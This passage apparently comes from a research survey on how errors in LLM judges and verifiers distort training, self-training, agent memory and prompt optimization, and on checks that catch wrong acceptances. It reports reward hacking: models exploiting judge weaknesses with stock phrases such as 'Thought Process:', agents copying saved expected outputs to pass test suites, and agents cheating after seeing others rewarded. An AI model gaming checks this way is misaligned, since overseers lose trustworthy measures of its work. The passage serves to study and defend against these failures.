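Other studies in the survey show that training can lead a model to exploit a serious weakness in the judge. In one, 94% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In another, 5 of 10 training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, within about 170 updates. The other five runs used the same judge and did not collapse, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train on.

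### Rubrics: two ways to earn the reward

For tasks without a definite answer, developers often give the judge a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria. The judge marks which criteria the response meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight.

This sum has a weakness even if every verdict is right. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that meeting easy criteria can make up for failing a critical one. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising emergency care and 1 point for each of five minor criteria, such as a polite tone. A reply that meets all the minor criteria but never mentions emergency care earns 5 out of 10, the same as a reply that gives only the emergency advice.

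The judge's errors can also grow during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge's verdicts with those of stronger models. Gupta and Joshi report that, on medical questions, a weak judge began with 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. As training continued, it credited the model with meeting more criteria, but the share of newly credited criteria that the model had not actually met rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

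The strong judge solved only part of the problem, because the trained model satisfied the rubric while getting worse in ways the rubric didn't cover. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared the model's medical answers before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. A more accurate judge would not fix this, because the rubric itself was a poor approximation of the target property.

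In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a rubric judge to see how quickly a model would find them. Gupta and Joshi report that the model exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 updates. It took longer to find biases less related to the task. A judge that looks reliable for the first 50 updates could therefore fail later in the same run.

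Researchers can look for this by having a second judge regrade the outputs as training continues. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does so every 20 updates with a stronger judge from a different model family, and tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models trained against judges that reason at length learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate them.

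### Most of the evidence comes from one model family

Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and few of the trained models have more than 32 billion parameters.

The choice of model matters because Qwen models can improve even when the reward carries no information. In one study the survey cites, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. The formula predicts no improvement from a random reward, because its J is zero.

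Researchers disagree about the cause. Training may bring out a useful style of reasoning that the model already had, or the model may have already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from memory when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Either way, a Qwen model that improves under a flawed judge may not have learned much from the judge's verdicts.

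This concern is greatest for results that rely on Qwen models and older math benchmarks. Zhu and Kang used Qwen2.5-Math-7B in their math experiments, but they found similar losses on competition problems released after the model. Rad and colleagues' code test used only one Qwen model. The plateaus and collapses in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* also appeared in OLMo models, on newly generated sums that no model could have memorized.

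## What happens when a system learns repeatedly from its own accepted outputs?

Self-training often runs in rounds, with each version of a model learning from the accepted outputs of the one before. Without a filter, the usual risk is model collapse, a loss of quality and variety that builds up over successive rounds. A filter can prevent collapse, but its errors then carry over from one round to the next.

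### One round with an imperfect filter

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good a filter has to be in a simple case. A model labels examples as belonging to one of two classes, and a share p of its labels are wrong. A verifier keeps correct labels at its TPR and wrong ones at its FPR, deciding on each example independently. A simple classifier then trains on what is left. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes as good as any classifier could be if

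p < 1 / (1 + FPR/TPR),

and learns the exact opposite of the right answers if p is above that value.

The condition holds exactly when more than half of the accepted labels are correct. For the judge in the running example, the model's error rate must be below 1/(1 + 0.3/0.9), or 75%. It is 70%, so this judge would narrowly meet the condition.

The sudden switch from perfect to perfectly wrong happens because there are only two classes, so every wrong label supports the same wrong answer. Feng and colleagues also tested a task with many possible wrong answers, in which a small transformer predicts the eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix. The model that generated the data was about 20% accurate. Training a new model on 10 million of its unfiltered predictions, 50 times the original training set, produced a worse model than the one that generated them. Keeping only the correct predictions nearly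 doubled the accuracy.

A further experiment added noise to the filter, so that it kept every correct prediction and a chosen share of the wrong ones. The new model beat the old one as long as the filter kept less than about 54% of the wrong predictions. At that point only about a third of the training examples would be correct, so the two-class condition was stricter than this task required. Wrong predictions probably do less harm when they vary widely than when they all agree.

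In a third experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an older open model, on an eighth of a news summarization dataset, then had it summarize every article in the dataset. They kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. A model trained on those summaries beat one trained on all the human summaries.

Although Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, it was a poor filter when it had no access to the human summaries. Selecting the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability worked about as well as choosing at random. Letting Llama-2 select from its own summaries, also without the human ones, worked better and produced a model that beat the original. The improvement may have had little to do with Llama-2's ability to judge quality, since the selected summaries also covered articles it had not trained on.

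### Many rounds drift toward what the verifier believes

All of these results cover a single round. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied repeated rounds in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. They found that retraining on filtered data can help at first, but that the model eventually converges to the verifier's judgments, whether or not they are correct.

Their simplest model estimates a single average. Each round has three steps:

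1. Generate many values from a bell curve centered on the current estimate.
2. Keep only the values between a and b, the range the verifier considers plausible.
3. Use the average of the kept values as the new estimate.

Suppose the true average is 100, the standard deviation is 10, and the verifier accepts values from 90 to 130. The first estimate, from a small set of real data, is 94. If each round generates enough values to make chance negligible, the estimate moves to 99.6 in the first round, 102.6 in the second and 104.5 in the third. By the fifth round it is 106.8, which is further from the true average than the original 94 was. It eventually settles at 110, the midpoint of the verifier's range.

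In this example, the verifier's range of 90 to 130 contains the true value, 100, but the estimate becomes biased because the range isn't centered on that value. When the estimate is correct, the lower limit removes about 16% of the generated values and the upper limit removes about 0.1%, so the average of the rest is 2.8 too high. The next round starts from that average and shifts upward again. The estimate stops moving only when the two limits remove equal shares, which happens at the midpoint, 110.

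Narrowing the range around the same midpoint would speed up convergence without changing the endpoint. If the verifier had only a lower limit, the estimate would keep rising forever. A judge that rejects answers for being too short but never for being too long could similarly cause answers to keep getting longer.

Yi and colleagues proved a corresponding result for linear regression, where the model estimates many numbers at once. Filtering reduces the random error that comes from starting with a small real dataset, but it adds the verifier's bias. The reduction in error can outweigh the bias in early rounds, but the bias determines where the model ends up. If the bias is large enough, even the first round makes the model worse.

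They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. A second network, trained on all 60,000 real images, selected the best 10% of these for each digit. The generator's score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, improved to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on the 60,000 images. Without the filter, quality fell severely. With filters trained on less real data, it plateaued early or declined.

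A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved for several rounds and then leveled off. Its filter compared each summary with a human-written one, so this experiment did not test an LLM judge. The plateau alone does not show that the model converged to the filter's bias, because a small model may have reached its limit.

### The same pattern in the running example

The reweighting formula from the section on training sets shows how this could happen with right and wrong answers. Suppose each new model reproduces exactly the mix of outputs it trained on. If the judge's errors were random, every round would multiply the ratio of correct to wrong outputs by TPR/FPR, which is 3 here. The share of correct outputs would rise from 30% to 56% after one round, 79% after two and 92% after three, and would approach 100% with further rounds.

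Now suppose that 100 of the 700 wrong outputs share a feature that always gets them accepted, while the judge accepts 110 of the other 600. Its overall FPR is still 0.3 and its TPR is still 0.9.

| Rounds of filtering | Correct outputs | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 48% |
| 1 | 56% | 76% |
| 2 | 67% | 89% |
| 3 | 68% | 92% |
| 5 | 64% | 94% |
| 10 | 51% | 95% |
| 20 | 27% | 97% |

The early rounds remove the ordinary wrong answers. After that, the remaining answers are mainly correct ones, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, and the favored mistakes, which it always accepts, so the mistakes slowly replace the correct answers. Accuracy peaks in the third round, but the acceptance rate rises steadily through all 20, so a developer who looked only at acceptance rates would think the system was still improving.

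Real training doesn't copy its data exactly, and developers often add new problems or human-written data, which would weaken the effect. But the example shows that a judge's average error rates aren't enough to determine how long self-training is safe, because the end result depends on the outputs the judge accepts most often, even if they are rare at the start.

### Self-play on grade-school math

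Zhou measured this kind of divergence in language models. The GSM8K figures in earlier sections come from the same experiment, in which Qwen3-4B answered grade-school math problems and judged its own answers without a reference.

In each round, the model wrote and graded four answers to each of 128 training questions, and Zhou trained it on the resulting preference pairs. After two rounds, the updated model answered the 1,319 test questions. An exact-match check, unavailable to both the judge and the training process, measured its true accuracy. Zhou repeated the procedure three times with different random seeds.

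The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a smaller five-round test, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

This judge did not meet Feng and colleagues' condition from the start. At its TPR of 0.964 and FPR of 0.651, the condition allows an error rate of up to about 60%, but 79% of the model's answers were wrong. Under the two-class theorem, accuracy should have fallen to zero, but it held steady. This is consistent with the eigenvalue result that wrong answers do less damage when they are scattered.

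Training made the filter almost useless. The judge's J fell from 0.31 to 0.06 on the new outputs, and about 21% of the answers it accepted were correct, barely more than the share before filtering. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, but the judge accepted them more often. The accepted wrong answers were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors. They were shorter on average than before training, so the model had not simply learned to write more.

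The exact-match control described earlier links the inflation to the judge's verdicts. Even perfect verdicts raised accuracy by only 3 points, so there was little to gain in this setting.

Other judges accepted many of the same mistakes. Zhou had them grade the wrong answers from before and after the first round of training, without retraining any judge.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
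|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the seed with the smallest increase for the three-judge panel. Across all three seeds, the panel's rate rose to an average of 65%. Of the 255 answers that all three judges newly accepted, 117 replaced answers that none of them had accepted. The training therefore produced mistakes that models from three different developers accept, although it used only Qwen3-4B's verdicts.

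When the panel was the training signal, accuracy did not change, but the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in that training, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before it and 85% after.

### When self-play does little harm

Zhou's main experiment used an unusual setup. The model had to answer in a fixed format with its longer reasoning turned off, which is why it solved only a fifth of problems it can normally solve. The judge's replies were also limited to 256 tokens (roughly 200 words). When the same model had room to work through the problems, it got 93% of them right. Making the judge commit to its own answer first largely removes the problem, a remedy discussed in the next section.

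Zhou suppressed the reasoning to imitate tasks at the edge of a model's ability while keeping the problems simple to check. That is a reasonable way to study the mechanism, but the size of the effect shouldn't be generalized to models working normally. With reasoning turned on, the gap after training was only 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the model was right 89% of the time, and after training, the judge understated its accuracy by 4 points.

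Model size made less difference than accuracy. With reasoning suppressed, Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters started with accuracies between 18% and 42% and ended with gaps of 53 to 64 points. A stricter judge also reduced the divergence. Llama-3.1-8B accepted far fewer of its own wrong answers at the start, and it diverged in the same way but less.

Zhou then repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, using five random seeds and 256 test questions. Before training, accuracy was 24% and the judge accepted about 65% of the answers.

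| Seed | Acceptance after training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 23% |
| 1 | 86% | 23% |
| 2 | 60% | 23% |
| 3 | 82% | 25% |
| 4 | 64% | 24% |

Three of the five runs showed clear inflation, with the judge's FPR rising from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. The other two showed none. Answers in the inflated runs also became longer, and 40% to 44% hit the length limit, compared with 14% before training. Qwen's accepted mistakes had become shorter, so answer length would not be a reliable warning sign across models.

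The two clean runs used the same model, judge and procedure as the three that went wrong. If the true failure rate is three in five, a developer who tried the procedure once would have a 40% chance of seeing no problem. Five runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

### How a judge's score shapes an agent's memory

An agent can repeat its own mistakes even without retraining. If it saves each past attempt in memory with a score from its own model, a wrong answer with a high score becomes an example to follow.

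*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models approve their own wrong answers to factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. These figures don't rank the models fairly, because the researchers did not establish the true answers in the same way for every model.

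If an agent prefers to retrieve records with high scores from its memory, inflated scores can make it retrieve wrong records more often. Suppose the memory holds 60 correct records and 40 wrong ones, and the chance of retrieving a record is proportional to e^(score/T), where a smaller T means a stronger preference for high scores. With T = 0.5 and accurate scores of 1 for correct records and 0 for wrong ones, wrong records make up 8% of what the agent retrieves. If every wrong record also has a score of 1, they make up 40%.

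Many agents instead look up records only by task similarity, so the scores don't affect which records come up. Scores can still do harm if the agent sees them, because it may rely more on a record marked as a success. Asadolahi and colleagues call these two routes the retrieval and trust channels, and show that their effects multiply when both are present.

They also model the feedback that follows. Let p be the share of trusted records that are wrong. The agent's error rate is e₀ when its memory is clean and rises with p:

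error rate = e₀ + κp,

where κ measures how strongly bad memories affect its work. Its new outputs then enter the memory. A wrong output becomes trusted at the self-grader's FPR, and a correct one at its TPR. The memory settles when the share of wrong records among the new entries equals the share already there.

For an agent that writes database queries, Asadolahi and colleagues estimated an e₀ of 0.32, a κ of 0.38, an FPR of 0.76 and a TPR of 0.90. With these values, p settles at 45%. If bad memories had no effect on the agent and its error rate stayed at 32%, p would be only 28%. The observed share of bad memories was 42%, which the researchers present as evidence that errors compound.

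That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the same agent with no memory got 47.6% of the queries wrong, not 32%. Even without feedback, applying the self-grader's two error rates to those outputs gives a trusted set that is about 43% wrong, very close to the observed share. The agent's error rate did rise from 32% to 61% after it retrieved bad records, and the pattern held among simple, moderate and challenging questions. But questions on a confusing database are likely both to be hard and to retrieve past failures on that database, so the bad records may not have caused all of the increase.

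### A memory that helps despite wrong scores

A direct experiment by Asadolahi and colleagues gives better evidence that the scores matter. They ran the agent on all 1,534 development questions from BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns a question into a database query. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past attempts, planned and wrote a query, graded its own work and stored the result. They measured true accuracy by executing the queries.

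| Version of the agent | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Memory with self-graded scores | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Memory with corrected scores | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

The corrected version differed only in its stored scores. A program lowered the score of any query that crashed, timed out, gave inconsistent or empty results, or searched for a name not found in the question. About 90% of the records it flagged were wrong. The corrected version outperformed the self-graded version by 1.9 points in the first run (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 points in the second (2.1 to 5.6).

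In this test, the judge's errors reduced the benefit of memory but did not eliminate it. Memory with inflated scores still beat no memory in both runs, by about 1.6 points on average. An old attempt can contain useful details about a database even if its final query was wrong.

ReasoningBank, the memory of self-judged strategies and warnings, is the more favorable case. Ouyang and colleagues reported that agents improved as the memory grew. Asadolahi and colleagues accept that result, but argue that self-graded memory helps when attempts that look right usually are right, and becomes risky when looking right is not a reliable sign of being right.

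Their model gives a rough idea of how much the judge matters. With an FPR of 0.3 instead of 0.76 and the other values unchanged, the share of trusted records that are wrong would settle at about 17% instead of 45%. A judge may achieve that lower FPR on tasks that leave visible signs of failure, such as an error page or an empty shopping cart, but probably not on obscure factual questions.

### Errors that outlive the rule that caused them

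Deleting a bad entry from an agent's memory doesn't always remove its influence. Suppose an agent that does simulated household chores stores the mistaken rule that it should put food on the table before heating it. It follows the rule on later tasks and stores records of those tasks too. If a developer deletes the rule, the agent can infer it again from the records.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They used three text-based benchmarks, covering household chores, online shopping and elementary science experiments, to compare ways of storing experience. They ran three open models through ten rounds of 50 training tasks each, then froze the memory and tested on new tasks. The table gives the average success rate over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

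| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Rules inferred from them | 49.0% |
| Both records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records, with temporary rules written for each task | 59.9% |

Adding stored rules to the records lowered the average. In the best-performing design, the agent wrote rules for the current task when they seemed likely to help, then discarded them. The agent also chose between several ways of using its records, which may explain part of the design's advantage.

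A closer comparison changed only whether the agent kept the rules after using them. Discarding them gave better results in all four settings. With Llama-4-Scout, success on household chores was 54.7% when the agent discarded the rules and 26.7% when it kept them, slightly worse than with no memory. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, discarding the rules raised success by only 3.3 points, from 92.7% to 96.0%.

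The success labels in these experiments appear to come from the benchmarks, not from a judge. Bad rules can therefore build up even when the agent knows which attempts succeeded, because it can still draw the wrong lesson from a success. A judge that accepts failures would add another source of bad rules.

The evidence that harmful rules lead to more harmful rules is weaker than the evidence against storing rules. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if agents did worse on the tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings, rules derived from attempts that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But agents may retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks, which would make both the old rule and the new one look harmful. The paper also doesn't report how many rules each comparison covers.

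An agent can also learn to cheat from another agent's record. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Sumer Vaid found that among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

### Optimizing a prompt against a judge

Developers can also improve a system by changing its prompt. A prompt optimizer, usually another language model, proposes edits, tries each version on a set of tasks and keeps the one that scores best. If a judge supplies the score, the optimizer keeps edits that raise acceptance, whether or not they improve the outputs.

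Suppose the system in the running example has two possible edits. The first raises its accuracy from 30% to 40% without changing the judge's error rates, so the acceptance rate rises from 48% to 54%. The second makes the system sound more confident without improving its answers, which raises the judge's FPR from 0.3 to 0.5 and the acceptance rate from 48% to 62%. The optimizer keeps the second edit and discards the first, even though only the first improved accuracy.

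Chance adds to the problem when the optimizer tries many edits. Suppose it tests 20 equally good prompts, each on a separate sample of 100 outputs. On average, the highest-scoring prompt will score about 9 percentage points above the true acceptance rate. The next round of edits then builds on that prompt, even though it is no better than the others.

An edit can even remove the standard that the system is supposed to meet. In the clearest of the prompt-optimization failures that Wahi reported in September 2026, an optimizer deleted the rubric. The measured error then fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so a developer who tracked only that number would have kept the edit.

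## Which checks catch or reduce wrong acceptances?

A developer can watch for wrong acceptances during training, change how the judge reaches its verdict, add evidence from outside the judge, or adjust the training update to account for the judge's errors. Researchers have usually tested each method on one kind of error, so a method that works against random mistakes may fail against mistakes that the model being trained can learn to exploit.

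### A held-out check throughout training

A held-out check uses deterministic labels that neither the judge nor the model being trained ever receives. The developer sets aside some tasks with trusted answers, has each new version of the model attempt them, and records both the judge's verdict and the label. Zhou used such a check, called a "hidden-anchor audit", to show that self-play had raised the acceptance rate without raising accuracy. The audit required little beyond having the model answer the 1,319 test questions and the judge grade its answers.

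The main quantities to plot are the acceptance rate, the true accuracy, and the judge's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate. If the acceptance rate rises while accuracy stays flat, the judge may be accepting more wrong answers. The cause may also be harmless: the model may have learned a clearer answer format, so the judge rejects fewer of its correct answers. The FPR rises only if the judge accepts a larger share of wrong answers.

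| Acceptance rate | True accuracy | FPR | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Steady | The model is learning the task |
| Rises | Steady | Steady | The judge is rejecting fewer correct answers |
| Rises | Steady | Rises | The model's mistakes are getting past the judge more often |
| Rises | Falls | Rises | The model is giving up the task for something the judge rewards |
| Near 100% | Steady | Near 100% | The judge accepts almost everything, so its verdicts no longer teach the model anything |

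Zhou also ranks settings by risk before training, multiplying the FPR by the share of wrong outputs, which gives 0.21 for the running example. The ranking matched the later harm in Zhou's experiments, but it would miss an error that starts out rare and spreads during training, like the trigger phrases described earlier. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, along with a trusted score to compare with the training reward.

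The held-out set also has to be large enough. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of using language models to improve prompts for reviewing contracts and code. Most of the held-out sets had four to eight cases, so a single case moved the score by 12 to 25 points. Even in the largest suite, where the score rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases, the 10.5-point gain on 19 held-out cases amounted to two cases.

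### Planted cases that no honest system can pass

The stored answer for one of Wahi's 47 contract cases wrongly required the agent to report a period in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no sensible reading of the contract supports. Some agents nevertheless passed all 47 cases because they had found saved results from earlier runs on the same computer and copied the expected text. When Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools, the pass rate was 68.1%.

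Wahi now plants such a case in each suite, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The check needs one extra test case, and nobody has to know in advance how a system might cheat. It would miss a system that copied only some of the answers and failed the planted case.

A developer can use an impossible case to detect leaked answers, and can plant outputs known to be wrong to detect a lenient judge. Gupta and Joshi recommend probing judges with such outputs, and cite a study that gave judges single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:" in place of answers. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these responses and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%.

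### Comparing a checker with a stricter one

Fuzzing tests software by running it on many generated inputs to find bugs. Ray applied it to the programs that supply rewards by altering answers in known ways, running a loose checker and a strict one on each result, and collecting the cases that only the loose one accepted. For example, a checker that reads the first number in a reply would accept "It might be 77, but my final answer is 78" when the right answer is 77.

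Adding rules to a checker one at a time shows which ones reduce wrong acceptances. Ray's loose math checker accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, checking for contradictory answers made no difference, and comparing numbers strictly cut it to zero. For code, wrong acceptances fell from 55 of 100 to 26 when the checker stopped accepting printed text as proof of a correct result, and to zero with hidden tests.

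The method runs on an ordinary computer before any training starts. But Ray inserted the bugs deliberately and wrote the strict checkers to fix them, so the zeros are not surprising. Ray also did not train a language model on any of the rewards. A replay on existing software is more informative. In the comparison of two open-source checkers described earlier, the looser one accepted ten extra replies, all of which mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer.

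### Making the judge answer first

In the self-play experiment, Zhou told the judge to solve each problem independently and to reject an answer if it was unsure. In an audit of 128 GSM8K questions, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge could still see the model's answer, but it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers.

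The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time, so it was able to solve the problems, but the answer it was judging had swayed its verdict. About 90 of the model's 128 answers were wrong, so the 1.2% rate is one accepted wrong answer, and the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

Zhou got a similar result in a larger test, which hid the model's answer completely, had the judge solve all 1,319 test questions, and accepted an answer only if it matched the judge's. The FPR was 1.2% before self-play and 1.0% after it, and the judge accepted 97% of correct answers. Its J was 0.96, compared with 0.06 when the same judge graded the post-self-play answers in the usual way.

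This method also worked as a training reward. In three self-play runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented a false improvement, but accuracy stayed flat. When Zhou trained Gemma-3-12B with Qwen3-4B as the solver, the FPR stayed near 0.5% in all three runs. The solver could reason for up to 2,048 tokens in those runs, while the ordinary judge had 256, which may explain part of the difference.

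The judge has to write a full solution to every problem. If it does so without seeing the model's answer, one solution can serve for all the model's attempts at the same problem. The judge then writes a reference answer, and a program compares the model's answers with it.

### Why the judge must be able to solve the task

Suppose a judge chooses its answer without using the model's, and accepts only an exact match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. This gives Zhou's independence bound:

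FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy on the tasks the model got wrong.

Chen and colleagues' formula in the first section gives a lower FPR than the bound because it spreads the judge's mistakes evenly over the possible wrong answers. The bound covers the worst case, in which every mistake the judge makes matches the model's.

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so if it had solved each one independently, its wrong-acceptance rate should have been at most about 7%. When it was told to solve them independently, the rate was 71.9%, about ten times higher, so it cannot have been following the instruction. The ceiling may be above 7%, though, because the 93% covers all the problems and the ones the model got wrong may be harder.

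The next table applies the bound to the running example's 300 correct and 700 wrong outputs, for judges that are equally accurate on both groups.

| Judge's own accuracy | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted, at most | Precision, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 279 | 49 | 85% |
| 70% | 210 | 210 | 50% |
| 30% | 90 | 490 | 16% |

A weak judge rejects most of the correct answers and does little to keep out wrong ones. The worst case is most likely when the judge and the model are equally capable copies of the same system, since they tend to make the same mistakes. Zhou's judge had an unusual advantage because the model answered with its reasoning suppressed.

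The method failed for Qwen3-1.7B in Zhou's coding experiment, where each judge planned its own solution before grading 16 programs per problem. The gap between judged and true success rose from 58.8 to 63.7 points for this model, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, but fell from 37.8 to 22.7 for Qwen3-8B. The results were almost the same when judges had to write a complete program instead of a plan. Many different programs can solve the same problem, so the judge can't rely on an exact match, and the bound doesn't strictly apply to code.

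### Changes that left the judge exposed

Larger judges and unanimous panels reduced wrong acceptances much less, as the earlier self-play results showed. Requiring all three judges in Zhou's panel to agree blocked hardly any more mistakes than using the strictest judge alone. Training against a Llama judge instead of the model's own verdicts still left a 40-point gap.

Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible mistake, then so is a majority vote, a unanimous vote or any other rule in which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection. Consistent with this explanation, the panel unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if the judges' errors were independent.

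Wahi, too, revised the judge's code-quality rubric four times without raising agreement with the reference scores above its starting level. Requiring the judge to explain its score before giving it then raised exact agreement from 43% to 52%. The evidence for this change is weak because, across 54 code directories, it produced five more matches than the previous round and three more than the original prompt.

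Another approach is to train the judge on inputs that have already fooled it. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, this reduced the average number of false positives during reinforcement learning from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But a new search found other short strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### Rules that can overrule the judge

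In Wahi's prompt-improvement system, an LLM reviewer can't approve an edit that a program has rejected. One model proposes an edit to a prompt, and the program checks that the edit is small, doesn't tell the agent to read files or run commands, and leaves the output format intact. The reviewer grades only the edits that pass these checks, and it can reject them. The system then reruns the tests and keeps the edit if the pass rate hasn't fallen.

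The format check addresses the failure described in the previous section, in which the rubric was deleted. Without a rubric, the software could not parse the judge's replies and silently gave every item a score of 3. That score happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real scores were.

Across about 50 rounds of edits, Wahi logged 13 rejections and reversals. In six of them, the program and the reviewer had both approved an edit that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tests was therefore the most useful check, but it also took the most compute. In one run it used about 45 million tokens, compared with 15,000 for proposing and reviewing the edit, while the program's checks took almost no compute. For some contract suites, an LLM judge decides whether a test passes, so rerunning the tests can still let a bad edit through if the judge is too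 lenient.

The same principle can improve a filter for code. In an earlier example, a test suite passed all 300 correct programs and 70 of the 700 wrong ones, so its precision was 81%. Suppose a program must now pass both the tests and the running example's judge. If the judge's errors are independent of the tests' errors, 270 correct programs and 21 wrong ones remain, and precision rises to 93%.

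Asadolahi and colleagues prove that, in their model of agent memory, a second check helps only if it tracks the truth and its errors differ from the original grader's. In their experiments, stronger models graded more accurately but still overrated many of the same records. Running the agent's database queries provided evidence that did not depend on another model's opinion.

### A model that can overrule the rules

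*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a rule-based checker first, then uses a model with 1.5 billion parameters to compare the rejected math answers with the reference. As in the grader for search questions described in the first section, the model reviews only rejected answers, so it can't remove a wrong acceptance.

Training with this combination raised the average score on four math benchmarks by 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 for another, and added 6% to the training cost. Most of the gain came from a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from answers that are hard to check. On the other three, the averages rose by only 0.2 and 1.6 points. The training questions also favored the method, because the rule checker had made mistakes on them.

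Gupta and Joshi point out that the small model's own FPR is unknown. This FPR matters more when a smaller share of the rejected answers are correct. In the running example, the rule checker on MATH-500 described earlier would reject 31 correct answers and all 700 wrong ones. If the small model recovers 84% of the correct ones, its FPR must be below about 4% for most of the answers it adds to be right. In the dataset that Xu and colleagues audited, 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct, so even a fairly lenient model would add mostly correct answers.

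### Weighting answers instead of removing them

A weak check can still be useful if it influences the result without deciding it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that trains on questions without stored answers. The basic method samples many answers to each question and rewards those that match the most common one, so it reinforces a mistake whenever that answer is wrong.

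Liao and colleagues add a second model that turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as several votes instead of one (five in the best setting). Suppose 16 attempts at the sum of primes give 78 nine times, 77 six times and 75 once, and the check passes one of the 78s and three of the 77s. Then 78 gets 8 + 5 = 13 votes and 77, the correct answer, gets 3 + 15 = 18.

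Keeping only the verified answers would be riskier than giving them extra weight. Suppose ten attempts give 77, but the check fails to confirm any of them and passes one of the five 78s. Filtering would choose 78, while weighted voting would still choose 77, by 10 votes to 9.

This matters because the check was right about only three quarters of the solutions, and 25% to 39% of those it passed were correct. The weighted vote still beat the plain vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 1.5 to 2.9 points per model. Hard filtering was less reliable. With 64 answers per question, checking increased the tokens used in training by 61%. With only 16 answers, the method used 60% fewer tokens than the plain vote with 64, and scored 20.0% on AIME 2024 compared with the plain vote's 15.8%. That exam has 30 questions, so the difference is about one question. With a very weak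 checking model, the vote was less stable than with no check.

### How many trusted labels training needs

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tests whether occasionally using a perfect checker can offset the harm from training with a faulty one. Using the perfect checker in every tenth update restored most of the progress lost when the faulty checker had caused a plateau, but only slowed the decline when it had caused a collapse. Preventing the collapse required the perfect checker in every second update. With 256 outputs per update and 500 updates, this raises the number of trusted labels needed from 12,800 to about 64,000.

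The models usually kept producing the trigger even when training succeeded. Once every output contains the trigger, the faulty checker gives them all the same reward, so the model learns only from the trusted updates. Those updates reward correct reasoning and don't penalize the trigger.

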